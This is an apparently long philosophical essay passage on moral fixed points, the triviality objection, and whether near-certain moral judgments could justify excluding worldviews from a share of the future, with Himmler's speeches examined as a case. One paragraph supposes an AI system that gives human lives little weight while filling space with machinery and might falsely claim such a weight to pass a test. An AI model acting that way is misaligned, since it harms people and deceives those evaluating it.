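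A claim can be nearly certain without being trivial. "The Earth is more than 10,000 years old" is about as certain as any claim about the distant past. According to *Age of the Earth*, a summary by the United States Geological Survey, radiometric dating of more than 70 meteorites shows that the solar system formed between 4.53 and 4.58 billion years ago. Changes in the isotopes of lead give an age for the Earth of 4.54 billion years, with an uncertainty of less than 1%. If the Earth were under 10,000 years old, these methods would be wrong by a factor of more than 450,000.

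Tens of millions of people reject the claim anyway. The NCSE's *Just How Many Young-Earth Creationists Are There in the U.S.?*, from an American organisation that defends the teaching of evolution, describes a 2009 survey by the pollster George Bishop. Answers vary a great deal with the question: 18% of respondents agreed that the Earth is less than 10,000 years old, but 39% agreed with a longer statement that God created the universe, the Earth and the first two people within the past 10,000 years. Only about one American in ten denies that the continents have been moving for millions of years, so the NCSE estimates that firm believers in a young Earth make up at most a tenth of the population, or perhaps 31 million people.

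More recent polls tend to ask about the origin of humans rather than the age of the earth, and someone can believe that God created humans recently on an ancient planet. Gallup's *Majority Still Credits God for Humankind, but Not Creationism* found in 2024 that 37% of American adults thought God had created humans in their present form within the past 10,000 years. Research Co.'s *Canadians and Americans at Odds on Origin of Humans on Earth* (2026) put the figure at 39%, with 29% saying this was definitely so and 10% saying it was probably so.

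Geologists don't become less sure because many people disagree with them. A claim can therefore be near-certain and still conflict with the beliefs of a large group. Anyone who thinks this is impossible for moral judgments has to explain why ethics is different.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel measured a sentence's content as 1 minus its probability before anyone investigates, so a sentence that becomes certain through investigation can still have a lot of content. "The Earth is more than 10,000 years old" has substantial content, even though evidence from isotopes and meteorites has made it certain. The objector can argue that ethics has no comparable evidence. If moral inquiry consists only of reflection on what words mean, it can make us certain only of tautologies.

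Fuqua (2021), in *Ethical Mooreanism*, mentions one proposed difference of this kind in passing. The philosopher Thomas Kelly suggested that scientific theories can overturn common sense, while abstract philosophical theories can't, because scientific theories gain confirmation by making successful predictions. No moral theory has made a prediction comparable to that of an eclipse. Another difference is that, according to an argument by the Princeton philosopher Sarah McGrath, we have no independent way to tell who is more reliable about morality. The Prindle Institute's *What Should You Do in the Face of Moral Disagreement?* summarises her argument. A geologist can point to a record of correct measurements, but a moralist who claims a good record has to assume that the judgments in it were correct. Ben Sherman, in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, answers that supporters of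 marriage equality and gender equality now have reason to think their opponents are more likely to be mistaken.

Fuqua himself holds that some moral truths are as secure as anything we know. He follows G. E. Moore, who said he was more certain that he was holding a pencil than he was of any premise in Bertrand Russell's argument to the contrary. Fuqua puts "recreational genocide is wrong" in the same class as the existence of other minds and the fact that human beings are not made of strawberries. He argues that its security comes from its justification rather than its popularity. If he is right, we can be certain of some moral truths without relying on prediction or on the meanings of words.

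That would undermine the objector's explanation but wouldn't produce a counterexample to premise 3. Fuqua is defending common sense against sceptics who deny that anything is wrong, and such sceptics don't usually want to commit genocide in a galaxy of their own. The people who have committed genocide said they were defending a nation, a faith or a race, and would have agreed that killing a people for sport was wrong. To exclude them, the judgment would have to condemn genocide done for their reasons. Many readers will feel just as certain that this is wrong too, and whether their certainty is justified is the harder question for both sides.

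The certainty of some moral judgments can also come from facts. Most people condemn the sect confidently because they are sure that pain doesn't save souls, so a judgment against it can be near-certain and still be rejected for the same reason as a claim about the Earth's age. Premise 3 is weakest here, since a worldview that depends on a factual mistake looks like a real rival that a near-certain judgment could exclude. But if superintelligent advisers corrected such mistakes before anyone divided the galaxies, few such rivals would remain. The remaining disagreements would be about values alone, where the objector is more likely to be right.

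### A strong version and a modest one

The case for premise 3 is older than the debate about the long-run future. In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick warned against sham-axioms, principles that seem self-evident because they are disguised tautologies. "We ought to give every man his own" sounds like a theory of justice, but the only general definition of a man's own is whatever it is right for him to have. The Stoics advised people to live according to nature, which for human beings meant following reason, but when asked what reason directs, they replied that it directs us to live according to nature. Sidgwick thought that students of ethics end up with such "incontrovertible but tautological and insignificant" principles because they want to escape from controversy.

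Sidgwick also tested the moral rules that people ordinarily accept. He held that a principle has the highest certainty only if its terms are precise, it still seems self-evident after careful reflection, it is consistent with other principles of the same standing, and other people don't deny it. Almost everyone accepts everyday maxims about honesty, promises and justice as long as they remain vague. When he tried to make them precise, he had to choose between alternatives that looked about equally plausible, or add so many qualifications that the result no longer seemed obvious. His survey is good evidence that premise 3 describes a real tendency, but it covers only one society's common-sense morality and can't show that there are no exceptions.

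Sidgwick believed he had found exceptions. One was the principle that people should not put a smaller good of their own ahead of a larger good for someone else, which he thought was as self-evident as the axiom that adding equals to equals gives equals. The principle is not a tautology, because an egoist must reject it. It also seems to conflict with the way parents treat their children, but Sidgwick argued that people usually do the most good by looking after those close to them. Others find the principle much less obvious than he did, and by his own standard their denial counts against its certainty.

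The objection has a strong version and a modest one. The strong version is that no moral judgment is both near-certain and able to exclude a real rival. The modest version is only that the usual examples, such as "gratuitous torture is wrong" and "murder is wrong", do not exclude a real rival. The evidence so far supports the modest version well. The strong version depends on premise 3 in full generality, which neither Sidgwick's survey nor the theorem about stronger and weaker claims establishes.

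If the strong version is true, there is no point in looking for a near-certain criterion, and those who want to exclude a worldview permanently have to argue that a lower credence is enough. The modest version leaves the search open, but anyone who proposes a criterion has to name a worldview with real followers who would admit to violating it. A single good example would refute the strong version but not the modest one. If the only example were a rule that excluded a handful of sadists, it would technically refute the strong version but wouldn't help anyone who hoped to exclude inquisitors.

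### A trivial principle as a demand for reasons

Defenders of "gratuitous torture is wrong" might concede that the judgment excludes nobody but say that it's still useful, because it requires everyone who causes suffering to justify doing so. The sect would have to state its reasons for others to examine, and its claim about souls might turn out to be unjustified.

Sidgwick made a similar point about the Golden Rule. Stated carefully, he thought, the rule says that if it would be wrong for B to treat A in some way, it can't be right for A to treat B that way merely because they are two different individuals. A difference in their natures or circumstances has to give a reasonable ground for it. He admitted that this doesn't settle how to act in particular cases and only puts the burden of proof on someone who treats others in a way that he would complain of himself, but he thought the principle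 was self-evident and important in practice. He also denied that moral notions lose their force just because nobody can define them exactly, since the main part of what they require is clear enough to guide "common people in common circumstances".

Dividing the galaxies is not a common circumstance, and the word "reasonable" in Sidgwick's principle raises the same problem as "gratuitous". An aristocrat who thinks that noble birth is a reasonable ground for beating servants can accept the principle and still beat them. People can always cite some difference between any two people, so the principle rules out only the conduct of someone who offers no ground except that he is himself.

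It is also doubtful that "gratuitous torture is wrong" places a burden of justification on anyone, since even a slave-owner who thinks a slave's pain counts for nothing can accept it without justifying himself. To put a burden on him, we need the further principle that severe pain always requires a justification, whoever suffers it. He denies that principle, as does anyone else who thinks some beings' pain doesn't matter, so the principle does exclude some values. Many people are also very confident of it. If the demand for reasons is useful, it is because of this substantive principle and not the tautology.

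A demand for reasons does fit naturally with conditions on a share. A court or council that can revisit its decision doesn't need near-certainty before asking the sect to explain itself. If the explanation is poor, the court or council can ban the torture and leave the farms and hymns alone. But somebody has to judge the explanation, as courts do when they decide whether an animal's suffering was "unnecessary". Rivals who agreed only that suffering needs a justification would still have to agree on whose pain counts, what can justify it, and who decides.

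## Moral fixed points: the claim that some certain judgments are substantive

The triviality objection assumes that the meaning of a moral judgment can make it certain only if the judgment is empty. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau deny this. They think that some moral judgments are true because of the nature of the concepts in them but still have real content. They were defending moral nonnaturalism, the view that some moral truths don't hold solely because of natural facts, such as facts about pain or survival, and weren't writing about who should get a share of the future. But if their theory is correct, the objector needs a better argument for premise 3, the claim that a moral judgment becomes near-certain only when its wording ensures that no real rival conflicts with it.

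### Four marks of a conceptual truth

They list ten examples of what they call moral fixed points, including that it is wrong to slaughter people for recreation, to humiliate others simply for pleasure, and to torture others just because they have inconvenienced you. They hold that any moral system for beings like us, in a world like ours, must include a good range of these propositions. By a moral system they mean a consistent body of moral propositions broad enough to bear on nearly every situation people might face. They picture all the possible systems of norms as territories on a map, with the fixed points marking the border between morality and neighbours such as prudence and aesthetics. In their view, someone who rejects one fixed point is to that extent an incompetent moral thinker, and someone who rejects a large number isn't thinking about morality at all, though they don't specify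 how large.

They classify the fixed points as conceptual truths because the fixed points have four marks. If a fixed point is true, it is necessarily true. It also has what they call framework status, meaning that it helps determine what the subject is. Someone who talks theology but denies that God is perfect, for example, probably isn't using the theist's concept of God. Denying a fixed point bewilders competent people, much as they would be bewildered by a claim that two sets with exactly the same members are different. The philosopher Sharon Street, a critic of moral realism, wrote that it seems "almost crazy" to deny that it is wrong to slaughter a baby in front of its captive mother. Finally, people can know a fixed point a priori, simply by understanding it.

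They offer the marks as good evidence, not proof. Christopher Cowie, who borrows their theory in *A New Argument for Moral Error Theory*, doubts that the marks will persuade anyone who isn't already sympathetic. A politician's excuses or a discovery in physics can bewilder us without involving a conceptual mistake. To know that our bewilderment at a moral denial is the relevant kind, we would already have to know that the denial violates a conceptual truth. He finds the same circularity in the other marks. Necessity, for instance, is evidence only if it is conceptual necessity. The complaint seems fair, and it leaves the theory plausible but without much independent support.

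### Truth by the essence of a concept

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau rely on an old view of concepts, which they trace from Aristotle to Frege. On this view, a concept is an abstract way of thinking about things that different people can share, rather than a word or something in anyone's head. Each concept has an essence, which normally determines what it applies to. A proposition of the form "*x* is *F*" is a conceptual truth if the essence of the concept *F* guarantees that whatever satisfies *x* also satisfies *F*. So "recreational slaughter is wrong" is a conceptual truth if the essence of the concept of wrongness guarantees that it applies to every case of recreational slaughter. No further fact in the world has to make it true. The 2014 paper doesn't defend this view of concepts, but Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau devote an appendix to it in their later book, *The Moral Universe*.

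They use a distinction from the philosopher Kit Fine to answer the obvious worry that the concept of wrongness contains no information about human beings. The set whose only member is Socrates contains Socrates by its immediate nature. It contains a human only through a chain of natures, because Socrates is human by nature. In the same way, wrongness applies only to the conduct of rational agents, rational agents act on intentions, ordinary humans are agents of that type, and ordinary humans are mortal and feel pain. By their own admission, this chain shows only how a truth about us could follow from the concept of wrongness, not that the wrongness of slaughter does follow.

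They also deny that conceptual truths must be obvious and empty. Their best example concerns knowledge. Many philosophers would have accepted that knowledge is justified true belief until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. In a similar case, a woman glances at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Her belief is true and justified, but she doesn't know the time. If this follows from the concept of knowledge, a conceptual truth can be informative enough to overturn a common opinion.

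Most of the fixed points also pass the substitution test, in which we replace a suspect word with a description that the accused would accept. "Recreational slaughter" is already such a description, since an observer could establish, without making a moral judgment, that someone killed a person for sport. Two of the ten do worse, because one contains the word "justly" and another the phrase "innocent people", and a rival can accept both points while deciding for himself what is just and who is innocent.

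The fixed points are therefore substantive. Their certainty doesn't come from a verdict built into the description of the act, as it does in the tautology "torture without adequate justification is wrong". But a judgment can be substantive in this sense and still exclude nobody. For example, the judgment that it is wrong to throw rocks at passing cars has content, but no known worldview recommends doing so.

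### How the qualifications reduce the content

The table paraphrases all ten examples and gives a reply that someone might make while accepting each one.

| Fixed point | A reply that leaves it standing |
| --- | --- |
| Slaughtering a fellow person for recreation is pro tanto wrong | "We kill to defend the nation" |
| Breaking a promise that someone relies on, simply for convenience, is pro tanto wrong | "We broke the treaty out of necessity" |
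| Humiliating others simply for pleasure is pro tanto wrong | "Humiliation teaches obedience" |
| Torturing others just because they inconvenienced you is pro tanto wrong | "They are heretics, not nuisances" |
| Imposing severe burdens on others simply because of their looks is pro tanto wrong | "We go by ancestry and character" |
| Satisfying a mild desire at the cost of many innocent lives is pro tanto wrong | "Our need is great, and they aren't innocent" |
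| There is some moral reason to give help that is easy and very cheap | "There is, and we have better reasons not to" |
| Others' interests sometimes matter more, morally, than our own | "Sometimes, but not now" |
| Other things being equal, one should act justly when it costs nothing | "Our laws are just" |
| Gratitude for a selfless and costly gift is admirable | "We agree" |

Words such as "recreational", "simply for pleasure" and "just because" make these judgments secure. "Gratuitous" removes every excuse by implying that there was no good reason. A motive clause does something similar by naming a bad reason and stipulating that the agent had no other, which is an improvement because we can check a motive. But the judgment then covers only people who act for the named reason, and few ideologies call for killing for fun or torturing people for being a nuisance. The sect that tortures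 dissenters to save their souls can accept every entry in the table, and so can a slave-owner who denies that his slaves are fellow persons.

The qualifier "pro tanto" weakens the judgments more than the motive clauses do. Let *w* be the weight that holders of a worldview give to the wrong of killing someone, and *r* the weight they give to whatever they think the killing achieves. They kill when *r* is greater than *w*. Calling killing pro tanto wrong means only that *w* is greater than zero, so a persecutor can set *w* at 1 and *r* at 1,000 and still kill every time. Even the sadist can accept that humiliating people simply for pleasure is pro tanto wrong, provided that he thinks his pleasure matters more. After the first list, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau omit the qualifier for brevity, so a sentence quoted from later in the paper can seem to condemn far more than they intended.

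Still, a worldview with a small positive *w* behaves differently from one that sets *w* at zero. If somebody offers the sect a painless way to save souls, the sect has to take it. An AI system that gave human deaths a tiny weight, and whose only other goal was to fill space with machinery, would move people out of the way whenever that meant giving up less than *w*. In a future with abundant resources, sparing people might mean sacrificing very little, so even a tiny weight could save many lives. But the authorities would have trouble verifying such a weight in advance, and a worldview that falsely claimed to have one would pass the test as easily as one that really had it.

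If we remove the motive clause but keep "pro tanto", the judgment that slaughtering a person is pro tanto wrong is still nearly certain. It also has a little more content, since it contradicts the view that some people's deaths don't count at all. Without either qualification, the judgment becomes an absolute ban on killing, which faces the same doubts as the absolute ban on torture.

They limit the fixed points to "beings like us" in worlds like ours. Such beings are mortal and embodied, feel physical and emotional pleasure and pain, are capable of friendship and self-esteem, have some empathy, and can reason at least minimally. They imagine a world where people regenerate soon after being killed, and say that killing there might not be even pro tanto wrong. They don't think there are such exceptions, and would drop the restriction if there were none, but they keep it to avoid relying on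 intuitions that their critics may not share.

An artificial mind might have no body, no pain and no capacity for friendship. If its owners kept a backup, they could restore it after someone destroyed it, much as in the regeneration example. The clause's full wording ("for beings like us, it is wrong to ...") seems to describe the agent, while the regeneration example concerns the victim. If the clause describes the agent, the theory doesn't guarantee that an artificial mind does wrong when it slaughters people for sport. If it describes the victim, the theory doesn't guarantee that people do wrong when they destroy artificial minds for sport. Both acts may well be wrong. But if the future contains such minds, an exclusion criterion will have to cover them, and a fixed point with this restriction may not.

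### Near-universal agreement

The theory helps nonnaturalists answer the argument from disagreement, according to which competent people disagree so deeply and persistently about morality that there are probably no moral truths, or at least that nobody is entitled to much confidence about them. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau reply that only disagreement among competent judges counts, just as geologists needn't worry about the millions of people who think the Earth is a few thousand years old. They add that almost everyone, across times and cultures, has endorsed the fixed points. In their view, anyone who rejects them has a conceptual deficiency, which may result from prejudice, ignorance or a limited imagination, and so isn't a fully competent judge.

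The triviality objection relies on the same fact. If nearly everyone in every culture has accepted the fixed points, then hardly any worldview conflicts with them, so they exclude almost nothing. A defender who wants a fixed point to exclude a large group must give up the claim that almost everyone agrees with it and rely instead on the diagnosis that those who reject it are deficient. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the theory to choose an exclusion criterion, but it doesn't contradict the theory itself, which requires only that the fixed points be true and known.

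Their most notorious example of someone with a possible deficiency is Hermann Göring, who justified the slaughter he ordered by appealing to his ardent love for his people. But someone who kills for love of his people isn't killing for recreation, and Göring could have accepted all ten entries in the table. The fixed points therefore leave out what we want to condemn in him.

### The conditional version and the anti-moralist

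Evers and Streumer (2016), in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, argue that conceptual truths about wrongness can't establish that anything is wrong. They imagine a Christian who believes that God rewards benevolence and that no faith without this belief would count as Christianity. The belief then has framework status for him. But reflection on concepts can't show that God exists, so it can show at most that if God rewards anything, he rewards benevolence. They think reflection on moral concepts can likewise show only that if anything is wrong, recreational slaughter is.

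"Unmarried men are bachelors" needs no "if", because the two concepts are identical and a man only has to be unmarried to be a bachelor. For recreational slaughter to be wrong, however, wrongness also has to exist. An error theorist, who thinks that nothing is wrong, can therefore accept the conditional and reject the fixed point without making a conceptual mistake.

For exclusion, the conditional version is nearly as good as the original. Let *e* be the credence that the error theory is true, in which case excluding a sect is neither a moral gain nor a moral loss. As before, *p* is the credence that the sect's worldview is abhorrent, *H* the harm avoided and *L* the loss risked. Denial now pays when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p* − *e*)*L*, which rearranges to:

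*p* / (1 − *e*) > *L* / (*L* + *H*)

The left side is the credence that the worldview is abhorrent, given that anything is. So authorities with a 10% credence in the error theory can keep a 96% threshold, because doubts about whether anything is wrong cancel out. They only need to be confident about what is wrong if anything is, and the conditional fixed point provides that confidence.

Nonnaturalists could reply to Evers and Streumer that wrongness, unlike God, requires nothing extra in the world, since a world that contains a recreational slaughter already contains something wrong. In response, Evers and Streumer imagine an anti-moralist, who lacks our concept of wrongness but has another, "wrong-anti", that plays the same role in his life. He tends to avoid whatever he judges wrong-anti and to blame people who do it. For him it is a conceptual truth that stopping a recreational slaughter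 is wrong-anti. If we call him irrational, he can call us irrational-anti.

Ordinary nonnaturalists can escape this deadlock because they think that some acts really are wrong and that no act is really wrong-anti. But if a property exists whenever a concept applies to some natural facts, wrong-anti acts exist too, and the theory no longer favours our concept over the anti-moralist's. This objection matters more for exclusion than the conditional version does. The anti-moralist may understand our concept, agree that slaughter is "wrong", and still protect the slaughterers. A criterion based on the fixed points would exclude him because his conduct violates it, but our only reason to choose it over his would be that it uses our concept.

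### Whether dissenters misunderstand the concept

The theory implies that error theorists are conceptually deficient, and Ingram (2015), in *The Moral Fixed Points: Reply to Cuneo and Shafer-Landau*, thinks this is a good reason to reject it. Error theorists and nonnaturalists agree about what moral concepts mean, but disagree about the metaphysical question of whether anything in the world fits them. So error theorists can't lack or misunderstand those concepts. At worst they miss some implication, and Cuneo and Shafer-Landau suggest this is because they give up highly evident moral propositions on the basis of much more controversial theories about the nature of morality.

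Ingram replies that this is how philosophers normally work. They collect their intuitions, make them consistent and look for a theory that vindicates them. If the theory runs into trouble, they revise it, and if no revision works, they conclude that the intuitions are mistaken and explain why. Some have reached this conclusion about free will, the reality of time and the stability of character. Error theorists may go wrong at one of these steps, but there is nothing wrong with the method. Without independent evidence of a deficiency, Ingram argues, we can deny that there is one, and so deny that the fixed points are conceptual truths.

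Kyriacou (2017) answers in *Moral Fixed Points and Conceptual Deficiency* that Ingram offers no other explanation of the four marks. Evers and Streumer had suggested a partial one, that denying a fixed point bewilders people because the error theory is emotionally hard to accept. Kyriacou also sketches how conceptual deficiency might arise. Someone who doesn't see that torturing children for fun is wrong may be callous, sadistic or egocentric, and these vices may keep him from seeing it. Error theorists, by contrast, find the fixed points as intuitive as anyone does and resist them only in theory. At worst, Kyriacou says, they are "meta-conceptually" deficient, perhaps because an excessive taste for sparse theories has made them narrow-minded. Ingram later replied that we are unlikely to find enough evidence for this charge of vice to save the theory.

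Whoever is right, this dispute is about people whom nobody wants to exclude. An error theorist may deny every fixed point and still be horrified by cruelty and devote a galaxy to kindness, while a persecutor may affirm them all. If the authorities excluded worldviews for the propositions they reject, they would exclude this error theorist and admit the persecutor. A sensible criterion therefore has to look at what people would do.

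### Why care about fixed points?

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau anticipate the question of why we should follow morality instead of "schmorality", a system of norms that leaves out some central fixed points. They call it an excellent question but decline to answer it because, they say, it is equally a problem for every form of moral realism. David Killoren turned the question into an objection in a 2016 article. He argued that if the fixed points are true only because of the nature of certain concepts, they give us no reason to care about morality. He took this as evidence against the theory, since it is hard to believe that the wrongness of slaughter has no bearing on what to do.

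Kyriacou replied in *Moral Fixed Points, Rationality and the 'Why Be Moral?' Question* that if the fixed points exist, they necessarily matter to rational agents. He thinks that only failures of rationality can make them seem not to matter. This moves the disagreement from the word "wrong" to the word "rational", and the anti-moralist has his own version of that word too. If he is told that his plans are irrational, he can ask why he should care about rationality in our sense, and the theory of fixed points doesn't answer that question.

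Other critics ask whether a moral judgment with real content could be a conceptual truth. David Copp put that question in the title of a 2018 chapter in *Moral Skepticism* (ed. Machuca), and Kyriacou lists him among the theory's critics in *From Moral Fixed Points to Epistemic Fixed Points*. In *How to Define 'Moral Realism'*, Swinburne (2024) argues that denying a conceptual truth should lead to a contradiction, as saying that a square has three sides does. He finds it implausible that denying a fixed point does so. He says a principle that required men to commit rape would be manifestly false but wouldn't contradict itself.

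If a list of approved judgments were built into the meaning of "moral", denying one of them would be a contradiction. Swinburne objects that anyone who disagreed with the list would then be using the word in a different sense, so nobody could disagree about basic moral principles or make progress in discovering them. He prefers a looser definition, on which a moral principle belongs to a system that includes almost all the fixed points and would probably survive ideal reflection. He is optimistic that centuries of reflection would lead everyone to the same system. If it didn't, he accepts that "moral" would have two or more senses.

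### Undeniable principles that cannot all be true

Cowie accepts, at least provisionally, that there are fixed points, and argues that they may destroy morality instead of protecting it. His example comes from population ethics, which compares possible populations of different sizes and levels of welfare. Gustaf Arrhenius proved that several principles of population ethics can't all be true, although each looks undeniable. One principle is that if two populations are the same size and each is perfectly equal, the one whose members are all better off is better, other things being equal. Another is, roughly, that there is some number of very miserable lives such that adding any number of good lives would be at least as good as adding the miserable ones. A third is that a slight gain for one person can't always outweigh enormous losses for any number of others.

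Cowie thinks these principles have the four marks about as clearly as the official fixed points do. They are more complicated, but so is the judgment about killing innocent people for a mild desire, once we write it out with the same precision. If they belong to the essence of the concept of goodness, the concept contains a contradiction, and calling something good is like calling something a round square. Making the principles conditional on something being good or bad doesn't avoid the problem. The theory then implies that if anything is good or bad, all five principles in the version of the proof that he uses are true. The proof shows that they aren't all true, so nothing is good or bad. Cowie doesn't claim to have established this. His argument requires such principles to be conceptual truths and to be inconsistent, and he presents both as serious possibilities.

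Even a reader who resists his conclusion should be less confident that the four marks justify near-certainty. If we grant the proof's assumptions about welfare, at least one of the five principles is false, so the probabilities that each is false must add up to at least 1. Coherent credences in the five principles therefore can't average more than 80%, well below the 96% required for a permanent exclusion in the earlier example. If the marks were enough to justify a credence of 99%, they would justify it for all five principles, but credences that high in all five would be incoherent.

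The judgment about recreational slaughter is probably safer than any of the five. It would be easier to persuade most people to give up a principle about populations than to accept hunting people for sport. So their confidence must depend on more than the four marks. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau say that the fixed points are highly evident but not maximally so, and that our evidence can't rule out that they are false, even if they seem plainly true after long reflection.

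### Outside morality, or outside the word "moral"

An immoralist sincerely endorses norms that conflict with the fixed points. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau mention Nietzsche, who in some moods celebrated power and the subjugation of the weak. They offer two diagnoses of an immoralist who says that recreational slaughter is admirable. He may mean "admirable" in a nonmoral sense, and then he and his critics have no moral disagreement, though they may still disagree about what there is most reason to do. Or he may mean it in a moral sense, and then he has made a conceptual error.

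On the first diagnosis, the theory implies that his judgments do not count as "moral" judgments. This leaves the practical dispute unchanged, since he still wants a galaxy and his critics still want to stop him. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a commentary on the philosopher Timothy Williamson, treats communities with rival evaluative vocabularies in a similar way. It accepts that such communities may all be stating truths, and holds that the underlying problem is about action, not truth or reference.

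On the second diagnosis, the immoralist is wrong, but his conceptual error isn't what makes him dangerous. People make conceptual errors about knowledge without forfeiting anything. Being outside morality isn't a crime either. Aesthetic norms are also outside it, and someone with no moral views who wants to fill a galaxy with untouched wilderness or beautiful crystals may never harm anyone. The authorities would have to exclude people for violating the fixed points, and a person doesn't violate them by leaving them out of his value system.

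The authorities don't need an immoralist's agreement to exclude him, however. If they are nearly certain that his conduct is wrong, premise 1 is satisfied whether or not he shares their concept. The theory could support their confidence, but its qualifications limit that support, because an act that is only pro tanto wrong may be justified overall, and nobody should permanently lose a share of the future for justified acts.

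The most useful candidate is the principle that it is wrong to harm other rational agents merely for the pleasure it provides. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau mention it only in passing, as possibly indefeasible. If it has no exceptions, it needs no "pro tanto", and "rational agents" could include artificial minds. It would exclude a sadist of any species, even one who insisted that his pleasure outweighed the harm. But it covers only harm done merely for pleasure, so it would not exclude anyone who tortures for a purpose beyond enjoyment.

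## Whether real worldviews reject these judgments

A ban on harming people merely for pleasure excludes a rival value system only if that system endorses such harm. The triviality objection assumes that no actual value system endorses this or any other gratuitous cruelty. History, anthropology and psychology all offer evidence about whether that is true.

The evidence is easy to misread because cruelty can be an act, a motive or a creed. A prison camp guard who beats a prisoner commits a cruel act, but he may think the prisoner deserved it, or feel ashamed the next day. If he did it for enjoyment, his motive was cruel, but many people have desires they think it wrong to satisfy. He has a cruel creed only if he thinks beating prisoners for fun is good, or at least not wrong. The objector can admit that cruel acts are common and cruel motives not very rare, and still say that nobody holds a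 cruel creed.

### Violence as a duty

Fiske and Rai (2014) argue in *Why are people violent?*, the opening chapter of *Virtuous Violence*, that most violence comes from moral conviction. Their examples include human sacrifice, revenge, honour killing, the torture of enemies and genocide. They condemn most of this violence themselves, but claim that the people who commit it often believe at the time that hurting or killing someone is right, rather than inventing an excuse afterwards. In the next chapter, *Violence is morally motivated to regulate social relationships*, they explain that the perpetrator is trying to make a relationship what he thinks it ought to be. An avenger, for example, wants to get even, and a father who beats his son may want to restore his authority.

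People who feel such a duty don't necessarily enjoy carrying it out. In *How Could They?*, an essay on the same theory, Rai points out that most of us think it right to jump into icy water to save a drowning person, but we wouldn't enjoy doing it. Violence can be just as distressing to people who think they must commit it, and they may need training and encouragement to go through with it.

If this is right, most violent people could accept that gratuitous torture is wrong, since they think they have a good reason for what they do. But "most" is Fiske and Rai's judgment from a large and varied collection of cases, not a measured proportion. They also use "moral" very broadly. In a chapter called *Rape*, they argue that many rapists have moral motives by their definition, although they see the rapist as the epitome of evil. A definition that broad would cover almost anyone with a grievance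 or a sense of entitlement.

The breadth of the definition does little to weaken the triviality objection, however, because a grievance is reason enough for a rival to deny that his torture was gratuitous. Moral conviction can also accompany enjoyment. Fiske and Rai stress in a later chapter, *The prevailing wisdom*, that people usually have several motives at once. A torturer who thinks his victim deserves to suffer, and also enjoys inflicting the suffering, isn't torturing merely for pleasure.

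### Himmler's speech at Posen

On 4 October 1943 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS and chief organiser of the Holocaust, spoke for three hours to senior SS officers in Posen, now the Polish city of Poznań. He told them openly that he was talking about the extermination of the Jewish people, a subject they would never discuss in public. In the passage that 70 Voices, a Holocaust education project, reproduces, he praised his men for having "remained decent" among hundreds of corpses, apart from "cases of human weakness". In the lines that follow, translated in *Heinrich Himmler's speech at Posen*, he said the SS had a moral right and a duty to kill people "who wanted to kill us", and had done it out of love for its own people. He also said it had no right to take even a watch or a cigarette from those it killed, and he promised death to the SS men who had stolen.

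Himmler also told the officers how to treat Slavs. In the *Excerpt from Himmler's Speech to the SS-Gruppenführer at Posen*, translated by staff at the Nuremberg trials, he says SS men must be honest, decent and loyal to people of their own blood "and to nobody else". Two days later he explained to Nazi party leaders why the SS was also killing children. According to *Himmler Speech*, which quotes the passage from a biography of Albert Speer, he said he had no right to kill the men and let their children grow up to take revenge on German children.

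The table compares some moral judgments with what Himmler said in these speeches.

| Judgment | Himmler's words | Could he accept it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gratuitous cruelty is wrong | The SS will "never be rough and heartless when it is not necessary" | Yes |
| Killing for personal gain is wrong | SS men may not keep one fur, watch, mark or cigarette | Yes |
| Killing for amusement is wrong | The killing was a hard duty that left his men's character unharmed | Yes |
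| Murder is wrong | An officer who won't work women and children to death on an anti-tank ditch is "a murderer of your own blood" | Yes |
| Anyone's death counts against killing them | The deaths of Soviet prisoners, in tens and hundreds of thousands, were deplorable only as lost labour | No |
| Killing children for what they may do later is wrong | The children would grow up to take revenge | No |

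Himmler used the word "murderer" for the man who refused to let people die, so agreement about the word means little. The SS even enforced something like a ban on killing for pleasure. In October 1942 Himmler gave SS judges guidance on men who had shot Jews without orders. Those with purely political motives would normally go unpunished, while those with selfish, sadistic or sexual motives would face trial, possibly for murder. The next year an SS court in Munich sentenced Max Täubner, an officer who had led massacres in Ukraine on his own initiative, to ten years in prison. The judges objected to his cruelty and lack of discipline, and stated that they weren't punishing him for killing Jews, because in their view the Jews had to be exterminated. So men who carried out a genocide could accept the judgment against sadism and occasionally enforce it against each other.

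Himmler may not have believed everything he said. He was speaking in secret, so he wasn't trying to win over the public, but a commander whose men have shot thousands of civilians has good reason to tell them that they are decent. His sincerity matters less for exclusion, because a regime that wanted a share of the future could endorse the judgments he accepted, whatever its leaders privately thought.

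His case also contains both kinds of disagreement that matter for exclusion, about facts and about values. He claimed that the Jews had wanted to kill the Germans, which was false, and well-informed advisers could have told him so. But his indifference to whether Russians starved, except when Germany needed them as slaves, wasn't a factual mistake, and correcting his facts might not have removed it. That indifference contradicts a judgment many people hold with great confidence, that anyone's death counts against killing them. So his worldview did reject a substantive moral judgment, but it rejected concern for outsiders rather than the condemnation of cruelty.

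He could also have said that his victims weren't fully human. In the speeches he called Jews a bacillus and Slavs "human animals", though he added that Germans treat animals decently. Scholars disagree about how much such dehumanisation contributes to mass killing. *Dehumanization and mass violence*, a study of Nazi propaganda from 1927 to 1945, reports that propagandists credited Jews with fewer human feelings as the Holocaust approached, and with more ability to plan and act after it began. Himmler similarly described Jews both as a germ and as plotting against him.

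### Moral rules in 60 societies, and in 256

Anthropologists might have noticed if some society had taught that cruelty is good. The best-known systematic search for moral universals, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse's *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), tested whether people everywhere approve of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property. It covered 60 societies, chosen to represent the world's regions, from the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies. To be included, a society needed at least 1,200 pages of reliable description and a professional ethnographer who had lived there for more than a year and knew the language.

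The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs on ethics and norms. Two of the researchers recorded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad, and a third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, checked the paragraphs they had marked as relevant. Agreement was moderate at first, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.58 overall and only 0.14 for dividing resources. Kappa is 0 when coders agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. The coders then discussed their differences until they agreed. In 961 of the final 962 observations, the behaviour was presented as morally good. The exception was among the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone.

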